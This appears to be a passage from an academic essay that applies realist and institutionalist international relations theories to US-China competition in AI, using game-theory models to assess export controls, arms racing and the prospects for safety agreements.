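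Walt would sort relations between the two countries into three categories: things they agree not to do to each other, things they bargain over, and things each does alone to protect its interests. For AI, the first might include hacking the other side's nuclear command systems, the second chip sales, and the third guarding laboratories against theft. When acting alone, Walt argues, each country should do only what its own protection requires and should not try to weaken the other.

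The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy similarly describes "a decent peace" on terms that favour Americans but that China could also accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls this claim baseless because it believes China wants to overturn the existing order, which would make China greedy in Glaser's terms. If the institute is right, reassurance will achieve much less.

Walt has become less sure that China will fail to dominate Asia. In 2023 he dismissed the danger in the Quincy Institute's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia*, and in *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) thought a Chinese bid would probably fail. But Walt (2026), in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, writes that there were always reasons to doubt that China would dominate Asia "until now". On the podcast a year earlier, he had said that American trade wars against the countries Washington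 needed as partners could prove him wrong.

### What the theory expects of the AI race

Defensive realists expect that trying to hold a rival back will cause some of the build-up it is meant to prevent. Jervis notes that countries dependent on foreign supplies often try to control the source, which he says partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. A country that cannot count on buying chips has a similar reason to make its own, even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

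How a rival interprets the denial also matters, because states tend to be suspicious when another state demands more than its defence seems to need. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60 per cent of the American number of heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70. The Japanese spokesman argued that the extra margin would make an American attack possible, and that insisting on it suggested Washington wanted to keep that option.

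Narrow controls should therefore be safer than broad ones. If Washington bans chip sales only to weapons laboratories, Beijing can see that it fears Chinese weapons, but a ban that reaches most of the Chinese chip industry looks like an attempt to keep China poor and weak, whatever Washington intended. Foreign Policy (2023) reported that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, replaced the goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies with "as large of a lead as possible". The magazine expected key parts of the chip controls that followed to backfire, as a defensive realist would. Controls may also be hard to keep narrow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on the West's Cold War restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc to question whether the chip controls are as targeted, or as powerful, as their supporters say.

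*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole 2018) describes another drawback of broad controls. Countries learn what each other's technology can do through trade, and they lose that information when trade is cut off. Meserole preferred controls on selected hardware, combined with official channels for sharing information about the restricted technologies. The hardware he had in mind, brain-inspired chips and quantum computers, has mattered less to AI than he expected, but his point about information has held up better. British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability because its developer had released the model, which they could not have done with a secret military model.

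The theory also implies that the race should be fiercest where attack seems easy and nobody can tell offence from defence, and calmer where protection is easy. Offensive realists have less reason to expect such differences, because they expect both countries to pursue any useful advantage. The intensity of the race also depends on how much each country thinks it would lose by falling behind. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while its supporters thought that would be catastrophic. Presidents could disagree about AI in the same way and make different decisions about whether to race.

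Finally, defensive realists expect some restraint where both governments fear accidents. A general gains nothing from a drone that attacks the wrong ship, and a rival's faulty drone could start a war that neither side wants. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to test its weapons and keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions, even without a treaty. It may also want its rival to learn how to do the same. This reasoning applies only to precautions that sacrifice little military advantage. A government may reject a safeguard that makes a weapon much slower in battle because it fears the enemy more than an accident.

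### Whether intentions can ever be known well enough

Mearsheimer mainly objects that intentions can change when new leaders take over. In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), a review of Glaser's later book, he denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. He also denies that the offence-defence balance is a useful concept.

Mearsheimer then accepts Glaser's theory for the sake of argument and raises a different problem. Defensive realists themselves say that great powers have often behaved recklessly, so the first state to follow their advice will have reckless neighbours. Its safest course may be to become much stronger than them, and Mearsheimer thinks it should even seriously consider a preventive war against a rising power. He concedes that this would probably make the reckless states feel more threatened and act more aggressively, which is the danger Glaser warns about. China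 also has nuclear weapons, so a preventive war against it would be unlikely to make the United States safer.

Glaser responds to the problem of changing intentions by arguing that restraint and worst-case planning are both risky. A state that shows restraint may face a rival that later turns greedy, but one that always prepares for the worst may make a peaceful rival hostile by frightening it. Glaser wants governments to weigh these risks using whatever evidence they have about the rival's motives. They can also choose forms of restraint that leave them able to defend themselves if that evidence is wrong.

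Glaser's answer is good where a country would have time to respond. If the United States slowed the training of new models for a month but kept its chips and engineers, it could resume if a new Chinese leader looked dangerous. The software example is stronger, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever comes to power. The answer is much weaker if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, because a country might notice the change in intentions too late.

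### Whether the theory can be proved wrong

Defensive realism can be made to fit almost any outcome of the race, because it has two adjustable variables, the balance between attack and defence and leaders' perception of that balance. If the race escalates, a defensive realist can say that attack had the advantage, and if it calms down, that defence did. If careful measurement shows that defence had the advantage all along and the countries raced anyway, a defensive realist can still say that their leaders misunderstood the technology, as in 1914.

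Some defensive realists also consider domestic politics. According to Mearsheimer, Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder (a different Snyder from the reviewer of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*) use the international system to explain restraint and conditions inside the state to explain recklessness. Jack Snyder blames recklessness on powerful interest groups that trade favours with one another. This account might fit chip companies and defence ministries, but it could explain either a race or a truce.

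Legro and Moravcsik (1999) accept that theories improve when scholars refine them to handle awkward cases. But in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* they argue that realists had borrowed so much from rival theories that little distinctively realist remained. Glaser avoids some of this criticism by offering a theory of what states should do. However, Mearsheimer points out that a state ignoring the advice is then not evidence against the theory, which makes it much less useful for forecasting.

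The remedy is to measure the variables before looking at the result. Researchers would have to use what officials in both countries wrote and bought before the period in question to establish whether those officials believed that attack had the advantage in, say, hacking. They could then check whether competition was fiercer there than in areas where officials trusted their defences. If it was equally fierce everywhere, defensive realism would have failed the test. Jervis acknowledged that his own framework could not easily explain why the European powers avoided war in a series of crises before 1914, when they already believed that attack had the advantage.

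## Why institutionalism expects room for limited agreements

Charles Glaser thought restraint was safer when a state could detect cheating in time to respond. Institutionalists study how governments can make such detection possible, and what else gives rivals reason to keep their promises. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the theory's founding work, Robert Keohane asked whether the trade and monetary rules that the United States had sponsored after the Second World War could outlast American dominance. He started from the realist picture of selfish, rational states under anarchy to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it.

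### Cooperation without friendship

Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each country's selfish policies happen to suit the others and nobody needs to negotiate. Governments cooperate when they change their policies to suit one another, which they only need to do if those policies would otherwise clash. Rivalry between the United States and China is therefore no argument against cooperation between them. It would be harmony if American and Chinese companies each checked that their models won't help terrorists make biological weapons, because each feared an attack at home. Washington would be cooperating with Beijing if it delayed the release of a hacking model until Chinese power companies had repaired their software, and Beijing did the same in return.

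Governments can fail to make a deal even when both would benefit from it. Keohane explained this with the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market. A seller knows whether a car is bad, but the buyer does not and will only offer a low price. The owner of a good car therefore keeps it. Dealers with a reputation to protect help solve the problem. Two governments negotiating over AI face a similar problem because each knows much more about its own secret programmes than about the other's.

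Keohane also adapts an example from Ronald Coase, in which soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while drying the clothes indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if no law protects the laundry, it can pay the factory $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. But Coase assumed that the law makes clear who is liable, that everyone is fully informed, and that bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds in world politics, and Keohane concluded that governments create institutions largely to make up for their absence.

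Institutions in this sense, which Keohane called international regimes, are sets of rules and procedures. They are not a world government, so the members have to carry out any punishment themselves. Inspections and regular contact between officials help members see who is keeping the rules. Repeated meetings give governments a reason to consider the long term, because a government caught cheating today may lose a deal it wants next year. Rules also link issues. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a tariff that discriminated against one country violated the whole agreement and justified retaliation. Once a forum exists, each new question is easier to negotiate.

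Keohane found that governments often obeyed rules even when doing so hurt them in a particular case. The United States, for example, followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for years although they limited its freedom of action, then broke them in August 1971. Governments also looked for ways around the rules. When Washington wanted to protect American manufacturers, it mostly pressed other countries to limit their exports "voluntarily", which avoided openly breaking GATT. These cases come from trade and money, where cheating seldom threatened any country's survival.

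### When repeated dealings make restraint pay

In their 1985 paper *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Keohane and Robert Axelrod applied the same reasoning to military as well as economic affairs. They argued that cooperation depends on the payoffs, the number of players, and how much the players care about the future. Game theorists can state the last condition precisely.

In the prisoner's dilemma with its standard payoffs, a government gets 5 for racing alone (*T*), 3 for mutual restraint (*R*), 1 for mutual racing (*P*) and 0 for holding back alone (*S*). Suppose the two governments play it every three months with no fixed end. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. A government has a low *d* if it is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. Each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races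 for good.

A government that always holds back gets *R* every round, worth *R* / (1 − *d*) in total. A government that cheats gets *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At that value, holding back and cheating are both worth 6.

Secrecy raises the threshold. If cheating goes undetected for four rounds, the cheater receives the payoff of 5 four times before punishment starts, and restraint is the better choice only if *d* to the fourth power is at least 0.5, which requires a *d* of about 0.84. Four rounds are a year in this example, about twice as long as the American lead in released models. An institution that exposed cheating within one round, or three months, would bring the threshold back to 0.5, which is Keohane's case for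 monitoring in mathematical form.

A bigger prize for racing alone has a similar effect. If *T* rises from 5 to 20, perhaps because a government expects the winner to gain a lasting military advantage, cooperation requires a *d* of at least 17/19, or about 0.89, even when cheating is visible after one round.

| Value of racing alone (*T*) | Cheating visible after one round | Cheating visible after four rounds |
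|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If a government thinks the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending each round, its *d* can be at most 0.9, however patient it is. With a prize of 20, that is barely enough to sustain an agreement if cheating is detected immediately, and not enough if cheating stays hidden for a year.

A decisive prize would be worse still, because a country that could disarm its rival would not have to worry about later rounds. The threat of punishment would then be empty, and no value of *d* would be high enough. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, expect US-China competition to stay more peaceful than many people fear, but accept that this could change if one great power alone had a foolproof offensive weapon. They think such a monopoly is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads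 quickly.

The formula shows when restraint can last, but not that it will begin. If each government expects the other to race forever, its best response is to race too, whatever *d* is. Permanent punishment is also dangerous when monitoring is unreliable, since one false alarm would end the agreement. Tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, allows a cheat to make amends, but this forgiveness weakens the deterrent against cheating. A government that cheats once and then accepts one round of punishment gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so *d* must be at least two thirds to deter it.

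Keohane expected secretive governments to have more trouble making agreements, because their partners cannot tell how committed they are and so discount their promises. American officials complained that their own government leaked "like a sieve", but he thought openness brought some advantages in negotiation. Secrecy is a bigger handicap for Beijing than for Washington. However, Keohane also recognised that an open government can look too incoherent to carry out what its leaders promise. Companies in both countries also keep their unreleased models secret.

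### What institutionalists should expect of the AI race

Institutionalists expect both governments to use export controls partly as leverage in negotiations. The United States would ease some limits on chips in return for something it wants, and China would do the same with rare earths. Washington should never make such a trade if its controls serve only to keep China weak. Keohane's work also suggests which trades will be easiest. When a government gives something up on one issue to gain on another, some department at home usually loses and resists. Trade officials can exchange access to chips for access to minerals within a single negotiation. Exchanging access to chips for a promise about military AI would be harder, because the officials who gave something up would not be the ones who gained.

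The theory also predicts that the United States will coordinate its controls with allies, since each ally that makes chipmaking equipment is tempted to take the sales that American companies give up. Lisa Martin, another institutionalist, studied a similar problem, economic sanctions, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) and found that countries cooperated much more closely when an international organisation was involved. During the Falklands War of 1982, for instance, Britain won sanctions against Argentina from the European Community partly because members linked the issue to their dispute over the Community's budget. Outside the Community, the United States waited until fighting had broken out before imposing sanctions, and Japan took only minor steps. The overall pattern is a correlation, and governments may turn to an organisation because they already agree, but the budget link is good evidence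 that membership mattered in this case.

Communication should also slow escalation, because a state with better information about its rival could plan for something more likely than the worst case. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government prefers restraint if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will hold back. If Beijing could use a hotline to explain that a cyberattack came from criminals, and give evidence that Washington could check, that might be enough to keep Washington's estimate above one third. Talk without evidence would do much less, and Keohane notes that the amount of talk is a poor measure of communication.

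Institutionalists expect cooperation on safety to start with sharing information and to deepen if that works. A report about an AI accident is easy to send, and the sender loses little if the other side sends nothing back. Each honest report makes the sender's next promise more believable, and officials who already meet can easily add a harder subject. The information shared would have to be about accidents and tests rather than ways to build better models. Keohane noted that weaker states have more to gain from shared research than strong ones, so the leader in AI would probably not join a joint research programme.

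Keohane thought institutions were harder to create than to maintain. Creating them often takes a dominant state, as with the trade and monetary rules of the 1940s, or a sudden crisis, such as the one that led oil-importing countries to found the International Energy Agency in the 1970s. No state dominates both the United States and China, so a serious AI accident might do more to produce an agreement than years of shared concern. Keohane and colleagues add that formal institutions are weakening and that informal groupings such as the G20 will probably matter more. Meetings and understandings therefore seem more likely than a large treaty.

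### The relative-gains objection

The most influential early critic of Keohane was Joseph Grieco. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misunderstood what anarchy does to states. They treated cheating as the main obstacle, but a state may also refuse a deal that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more and could later use the difference against it. Grieco expressed this as

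*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *U* is the value of the deal to a state, *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much it cares about the gap.

Suppose that sharing methods for testing AI models would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 6, and that having no deal is worth zero. The deal's value to Washington is 4 − 2*k*, where 2 is the gap between the gains and *k* is the weight Washington gives that gap. If *k* is 1, Washington gets 2 and accepts. If *k* is 3, it gets −2 and refuses, although the deal would leave it better off in absolute terms. China could close the gap by giving the United States something worth 1 to each country. Each side would then gain 5, and both should accept whatever *k* is. Keohane's linked issues make such concessions easier, if the two governments can agree on what each is gaining.

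Grieco expected *k* to be higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher when a state can easily turn its gains into power. Both conditions fit the AI race. Equal gains would only partly solve the problem, because either side could open a new gap by cheating. If *k* is 1, racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 10 instead of 5, and the threshold for *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.78. In the stag hunt, racing alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint once *k* is above two thirds. Two governments that would prefer mutual restraint if they considered only their own gains would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back.

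A simple game can't prove that governments have a high or low *k*. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that liberals can't use such games to dismiss the realist worry, since anyone can convert the payoffs from absolute gains into relative ones. In 1991 Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal separately tried to work out when the worry is justified.

Powell argued that a gap in gains matters when a state could later use force to exploit it. If war would be very destructive, the state that gained less has little to fear. Snidal argued that such gaps matter less when there are many countries. A state that refuses a deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind both that partner and the country that takes its place. States can also find allies against any country that becomes too strong. With only two rivals, any relative gain by one is a loss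 for the other, and there may be no third country strong enough to restore the balance. The AI race has two clear leaders, so Snidal's argument offers little reassurance there. Powell's offers more because both countries have nuclear weapons, but it applies only to uses of AI that nuclear weapons can deter. A lead in hacking, for example, might be useful for spying or coercion without any war.

### Mearsheimer and the institutionalists

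Mearsheimer (1994/95), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, criticized institutionalism more broadly, arguing that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior". NATO, for example, helped keep the peace in Europe, but he saw it as an American tool for managing power and credited the peace to the balance between the two superpowers.

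Some institutionalists had suggested that their theory applied mainly to economics, where cheating seldom threatens a state's survival. Mearsheimer replied that nobody can separate economics from security when military strength depends on wealth. He cited Michael Mastanduno's finding that worries about relative gains, rather than about cheating, influenced American policy toward Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Since Japan was an ally with no prospect of attacking the United States, Americans would surely worry more about relative gains from AI when the rival is China.

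Mearsheimer also thought that Powell and Snidal had rescued institutionalism only by borrowing from realism, since Powell relied on the technology of war and Snidal on the distribution of power. He doubted that their conditions were common. Even during the Cold War, when huge nuclear arsenals made conquest hopeless, the superpowers competed intensely and cared about relative gains. He accepted that they had signed arms control agreements, and said rivals can do so when the terms roughly match the balance of power and deal with the fear of cheating. This concession is significant because institutionalists say institutions exist to deal with that fear.

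By then Keohane had admitted that he "did make a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues", but he did not abandon the theory. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) argued that it applies to security as well as economics, and that information is especially valuable in security, where states that lack it tend to plan for the worst. They thought disputes over relative gains could even make institutions more important. An institution can, for instance, publish figures on military spending so that each member can see whether another is pulling ahead. It can also give states an obvious agreement to settle on when several are possible and each side prefers a different one.

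Keohane and Martin also asked why governments spend so much on institutions that supposedly make no difference. In 1990 Mearsheimer had predicted that without the Soviet threat, NATO would probably break up and the European Community would weaken. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and admitted three more countries, and NATO was studying how to admit new members. Mearsheimer's forecast had failed, but it is less clear that this growth supports Keohane and Martin's view, since an institution can grow without changing what its members do.

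Better evidence came from Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea. He found that new rules on which tanks ships could use sharply reduced deliberate discharges, and that other plausible causes did not explain the change. Inspecting a ship's tanks in port is easier than detecting a discharge in mid-ocean. The case shows that well-designed rules can change behaviour, although governments did not see their rivals' tankers as a threat to their survival.

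Institutionalists should forecast US-China agreements on shared dangers well before any limit on the AI race itself. Both governments would lose if criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, or if a faulty military system started a war. Agreement on the race itself is harder because one country's lead is the other's deficit. This comes close to the case in which Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions will not matter, where there are only two states and their interests conflict perfectly.

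### Depth and compliance

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them, so a high rate of compliance can be misleading. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they usually also make cheating more tempting and so need stronger enforcement.

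The repeated game gives the same result. A shallow deal might raise each side's payoff from 1 to 1.2 and give a cheater 1.3. The threshold for *d* is then 0.1/0.3, or one third, so even fairly impatient governments would comply. A deep deal might raise each payoff to 6 and give a cheater 16, which doubles the threshold to two thirds. Each government gains 25 times as much from the deep deal but is much less likely to keep it.

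A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is shallow if neither military wanted to hand control to a machine. A promise to hold back a more powerful hacking model, or to let foreign inspectors into data centres, would be deep. To judge an agreement's depth, researchers would have to use each government's budgets, orders and internal rules to establish what it was planning beforehand. They would then have to see whether it kept the agreement once it could gain by cheating.

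Both offensive realism and institutionalism are consistent with any number of shallow agreements, but institutionalists have reason to expect some of these to deepen as officials learn whom they can trust. It would count heavily against institutionalism if Washington and Beijing exchanged information for many years and never accepted a burdensome limit, while both still believed that one would make them safer, unless compliance had remained impossible to check. A burdensome limit that lasted would count in the theory's favour, particularly if the two governments had rejected the same limit before they could check compliance.

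Enforcement is harder between two great powers than in a trade organisation with many members, because no large group of other countries is ready to punish a breach. Washington could punish Chinese cheating by cutting off chips, and Beijing could punish American cheating by cutting off rare earths, but each would hurt its own companies by doing so. A country that has already imposed these penalties for other reasons also has less left to threaten.

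## Where the predictions differ and what would test them

All three theories expect an AI race, but they disagree about how much of the conflict is avoidable and whether institutions change what governments want and do or only reflect it. Robert Jervis examined this debate in a 1999 article, *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*. In a later survey of the field, *Theories of International Relations*, he warned against exaggerating the gap between the schools, especially between institutionalism and defensive realism.

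### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Suppose the US and China are racing to build models that can break into each other's power grids. Theorists from the three schools would agree that this is happening but disagree about whether it could have been avoided. An offensive realist would say that no prudent policy could have prevented it. A defensive realist would ask whether one government had frightened the other more than it needed to, perhaps with export controls much wider than its security required. An institutionalist would ask whether both would have held back if each could have seen what the other was building.

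Nobody can rerun the race with a different policy, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Jervis uses John Foster Dulles as one example in examining whether leaders matter. Dulles called for a more dynamic policy against communism during the 1952 election campaign. But as secretary of state in December 1954, he rejected the military chiefs' call for a more aggressive policy, because experience had shown how hard it was to go much further. He had ended up close to the old policy despite his different views, which is some evidence that circumstances constrained him.

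Researchers could compare AI policy in the same way across presidents and technologies, and before and after the two governments began sharing information. They would need to include areas where competition stayed mild. Jervis points out that someone who studies only crises that led to war cannot tell whether the supposed causes were also present in those that ended peacefully.

### Whether institutions change what states want

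Jervis says that institutionalists differ from defensive realists only in believing that institutions can develop "a life of their own", and so diverge from the leading states' preferences or even shape those preferences. A defensive realist could accept a US-China inspection scheme as a tool that two frightened governments had built for their own purposes, but would be surprised if the scheme kept influencing those governments after their purposes had changed.

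An inspection scheme could affect the race by making cheating visible, without changing anyone's aims, and few defensive realists would object to that idea. It could also change those aims. Officials who had run joint safety tests for ten years might come to value them and defend them against a sceptical new president. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are poorly suited to studying such a change, because the analyst fixes the payoffs before play begins. Jervis similarly objected in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* that this approach to anarchy takes preferences as given.

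He also noted that scholars have applied institutionalism mainly to economics and, within security, to institutions among allies. He thought it much less clear that institutions could ease deep conflicts of interest, and the AI race is probably one of those.

### The predictions side by side

In the table below, "technology denial" means keeping a technology or material from a rival. It covers both American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths.

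| Outcome | Offensive realism | Defensive realism | Institutionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology denial** | Expected: controls stay as long as they hurt the rival more. Against: the leader loosens them while ahead and gets nothing for it. | Expected: broad controls provoke more retaliation than narrow ones. Against: the rival reacts the same way to both. | Expected: governments trade controls for concessions. Against: they keep refusing trades that would benefit both and that each could check. |
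| **Arms-race escalation** | Expected: both sides pursue every useful military advantage. Against: one gives up a useful capability that it could afford. | Expected: competition is fiercest where attack seems easy and intentions are hard to read. Against: it is equally fierce everywhere. | Expected: competition slows where the two sides exchange information they can check. Against: years of such exchange make no difference. |
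| **Safety cooperation** | Expected: agreements leave the balance of power alone. Against: both sides keep a burdensome limit for years. | Expected: each side takes precautions against accidents, even without a treaty. Against: both neglect precautions that would cost them little military advantage. | Expected: small agreements deepen as compliance becomes visible. Against: they stay shallow although both sides want more and could check it. |

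Any of these contrary observations would weaken a theory without refuting it. Jervis uses the word "test" loosely, to mean looking at relevant evidence rather than proving or disproving a claim. Legro and Moravcsik, severe critics of recent realism, accept that many specific realist theories are testable and do not fault realism for failing to make exact predictions. A theory can be useful if it shows that one result is clearly more likely than another, even if it cannot predict when that result will occur.

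### Evidence that fits every theory

Competitive speeches are weak evidence for choosing between the theories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's proclamation, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader would talk like this whether he was bent on dominance, feared falling behind, or wanted a stronger position in negotiations. Some of the talk may also have domestic origins. The same article cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-linked actors created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, and adds that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

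Peaceful speeches are also weak evidence for deciding between the theories. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. Talks that produce no commitments also demand little of either government, so even offensive realists expect some.

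Rising military budgets in both countries would also be weak evidence for any one theory. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation, in which two militaries buy similar things for their own reasons. If China and the United States both bought more AI-guided drones, researchers would still have to find out whether either had changed its plans because of the other. Espionage would be even weaker evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that rivals might keep pace with an American superintelligence project by stealing its research, but a state could do that out of ambition or fear.

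### Evidence that separates the theories

If a leader loosened its controls while still ahead, that would count against offensive realism, and how and why it did so would show which rival theory fits better. If Washington allowed more chip sales in return for steady supplies of rare earths, the outcome would fit institutionalism best. If it narrowed the controls on its own initiative to calm Beijing, defensive realism would fit better. The same test applies to Beijing if it eases its limits on rare earths before other countries have built enough mines and refineries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats repeated American loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced, but the loosening alone does not show why Washington did it.

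Restraint is more informative when it requires a government to give up some capability. Patell and Guest explain that the gains from exploiting a decisive lead in AI might be so large that an aggressive state would accept a modest loss to look harmless. Good behaviour now may also be a poor guide to how a country would act once AI had made it far more powerful. A step that made later aggression difficult or impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, would be better evidence. As a hypothetical example, the United States might dismantle a system for tracking Chinese missile submarines in a way it could not quickly reverse.

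The Cold War offers a partial precedent for restraint. Patell and Guest note that the United States at some points designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Mearsheimer could reply that the United States could not have won such a war anyway, so it gave up little. A similar reply would be harder to make about a country that gave up an AI capability it expected to work.

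An agreement that survived a crisis would help to distinguish institutionalist predictions from those of both kinds of realist. Suppose Washington and Beijing had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents before a confrontation over Taiwan began. If both still feared accidents, defensive realists would also expect the warnings to continue. The evidence would favour institutionalism only if one government now had a good reason to stop but continued because of the agreement, perhaps to avoid losing inspections or other deals tied to it.

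The US and China may sign only the AI agreements they expect to last, so a fair test of such agreements would also have to consider the ones they discussed and rejected. Jervis describes the same difficulty with peacekeeping. Peace may hold where peacekeepers go, but that proves little if governments mostly send them to the less bitter conflicts.

Defensive realists expect China to retaliate harder against broader American controls, and evidence of this pattern could help distinguish their theory from offensive realism. But broader controls also do more damage, so a government that cared only about the damage might retaliate harder too. Evidence that Chinese officials saw broader controls as a sign of hostile intentions would therefore support defensive realism more strongly than the size of the retaliation alone.

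Jervis raises two general problems that complicate this comparison. Earlier events influence later ones, so if Washington tightened its controls three times, a harsh response to the third round might be a response to all three. Governments also choose policies with the other side's likely response in mind. American officials might choose narrow controls when they expected severe retaliation, which would make narrow controls look more provocative than they were.

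### How much one observation should count

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one theory than under another. To use invented figures, suppose that someone gives each of the three theories a one-in-three chance of being the best guide to the race. Washington then loosens its chip controls and gets nothing in return. Suppose the chance of this was 10 per cent under offensive realism, 30 per cent under defensive realism and 20 per cent under institutionalism, under which one would expect a trade.

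Each theory's updated estimate is its starting chance multiplied by its figure, divided by the total of the three results. Offensive realism falls to 17 per cent, defensive realism rises to 50, and institutionalism stays at 33. A belligerent speech would change the estimates far less. If the speech had a 95 per cent chance of occurring under offensive realism and 90 per cent under each of the others, offensive realism would rise only from 33 to 35 per cent.

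An analyst can easily count the same evidence several times. If Washington issued three export licences under a single policy and the analyst treated them as independent observations, that one decision would raise the probability of defensive realism to 75 per cent.

The result also depends on which explanations are compared. Suppose a fourth, lobbying by chip companies, made the loosening 60 per cent likely, and each of the four began with a probability of 25 per cent. Lobbying would then rise to 50 per cent and offensive realism would fall to 8 per cent. Defensive realism would stay at 25 per cent, so the loosening, which seemed to favour it strongly, would not support it.

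### Hindsight, and the forecasts made in advance

Explaining an event after it happens can make a theory's failed prediction look better than it was. An analyst who already knows that Washington loosened its controls may decide that offensive realism implied a 25 per cent chance of this, rather than 10. In the example with three theories, that change returns the probability that offensive realism is right to 33 per cent, where it started.

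Scholars have long judged these theories in hindsight. In the 1980s, Grieco saw the international tensions of the 1970s as largely confirming realism and undermining liberal institutionalism, while Keohane, looking at the same period, was impressed by how much economic cooperation had survived the decline of American power.

The same problem affects the table above. Few theorists published dated predictions about AI, so most of its entries apply general theories to a race whose main events are already known. Some relevant work did appear in advance:

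- **Before the chip controls of October 2022.** In May 2018, Michael Horowitz published *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. A summary of it opens with bold claims about AI's importance, including Elon Musk's warning that unchecked AI could spark a third world war, which do not favour any one theory. Meserole applied the security dilemma to AI in the same year. In 2019, Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. Mearsheimer himself wrote in 2021 that it was too late to do much about China's rise, a forecast about Chinese power in general that the chip controls have since put to the test.
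- **After the controls but before the talks agreed in September 2026.** Foreign Policy expected in 2023 that key parts of the controls would backfire. Mearsheimer said in October 2024 that AI would not end great-power competition, which was a safe forecast because the other two schools expect competition as well. In January 2025 *The Manhattan Trap* argued that an American race to superintelligence would defeat itself, but a fair test would require Washington to attempt one.

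*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), also written before the talks, argued that states compete to protect themselves rather than from a desire for dominance. It warned that they might still make destabilising bids for economic and military dominance through AI. The motive it describes is consistent with defensive realism, but also with Mearsheimer's view that states seek dominance in order to survive. A bid for dominance would therefore fit the paper's forecast without showing whether the bid was the only prudent course, as Mearsheimer would argue, or an avoidable mistake.

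## How large the prize is and whether holding back can be rational

Whether a bid for dominance through AI would be prudent depends on what the winner would get and what could go wrong. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a government gets 5 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint, account for only one danger, that a rival might have more AI. They leave out the risk that a hurried developer could lose control of its system or help terrorists build weapons, which would harm people in both countries.

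### Adding a shared catastrophe

Suppose that if either country races, there is a chance *c* of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of −10, and that mutual restraint carries no such risk. A government that races alone then gets 5 with probability 1 − *c* and −10 with probability *c*, or 5 − 15*c* on average. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint if *c* is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

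| Chance of disaster (*c*) | Races alone (*T*) | Both hold back (*R*) | Both race (*P*) | Holds back alone (*S*) | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.1 | −1 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.15 | 2.75 | 3 | −0.65 | −1.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1.2 | −2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 | −4.5 | −5 | 8% |

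At 20 per cent the game has become a stag hunt. A government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because one racer already exposes everyone to the full danger.

Suppose, contrary to that last assumption, that each racing country brings its own independent 20 per cent chance of disaster. If both race, the chance of disaster is 36 per cent and each country's payoff is −2.96, which is worse than the −2 it would get by holding back alone. Each government then does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. The case for restraint therefore depends a good deal on how much danger a second hurried project adds to the first.

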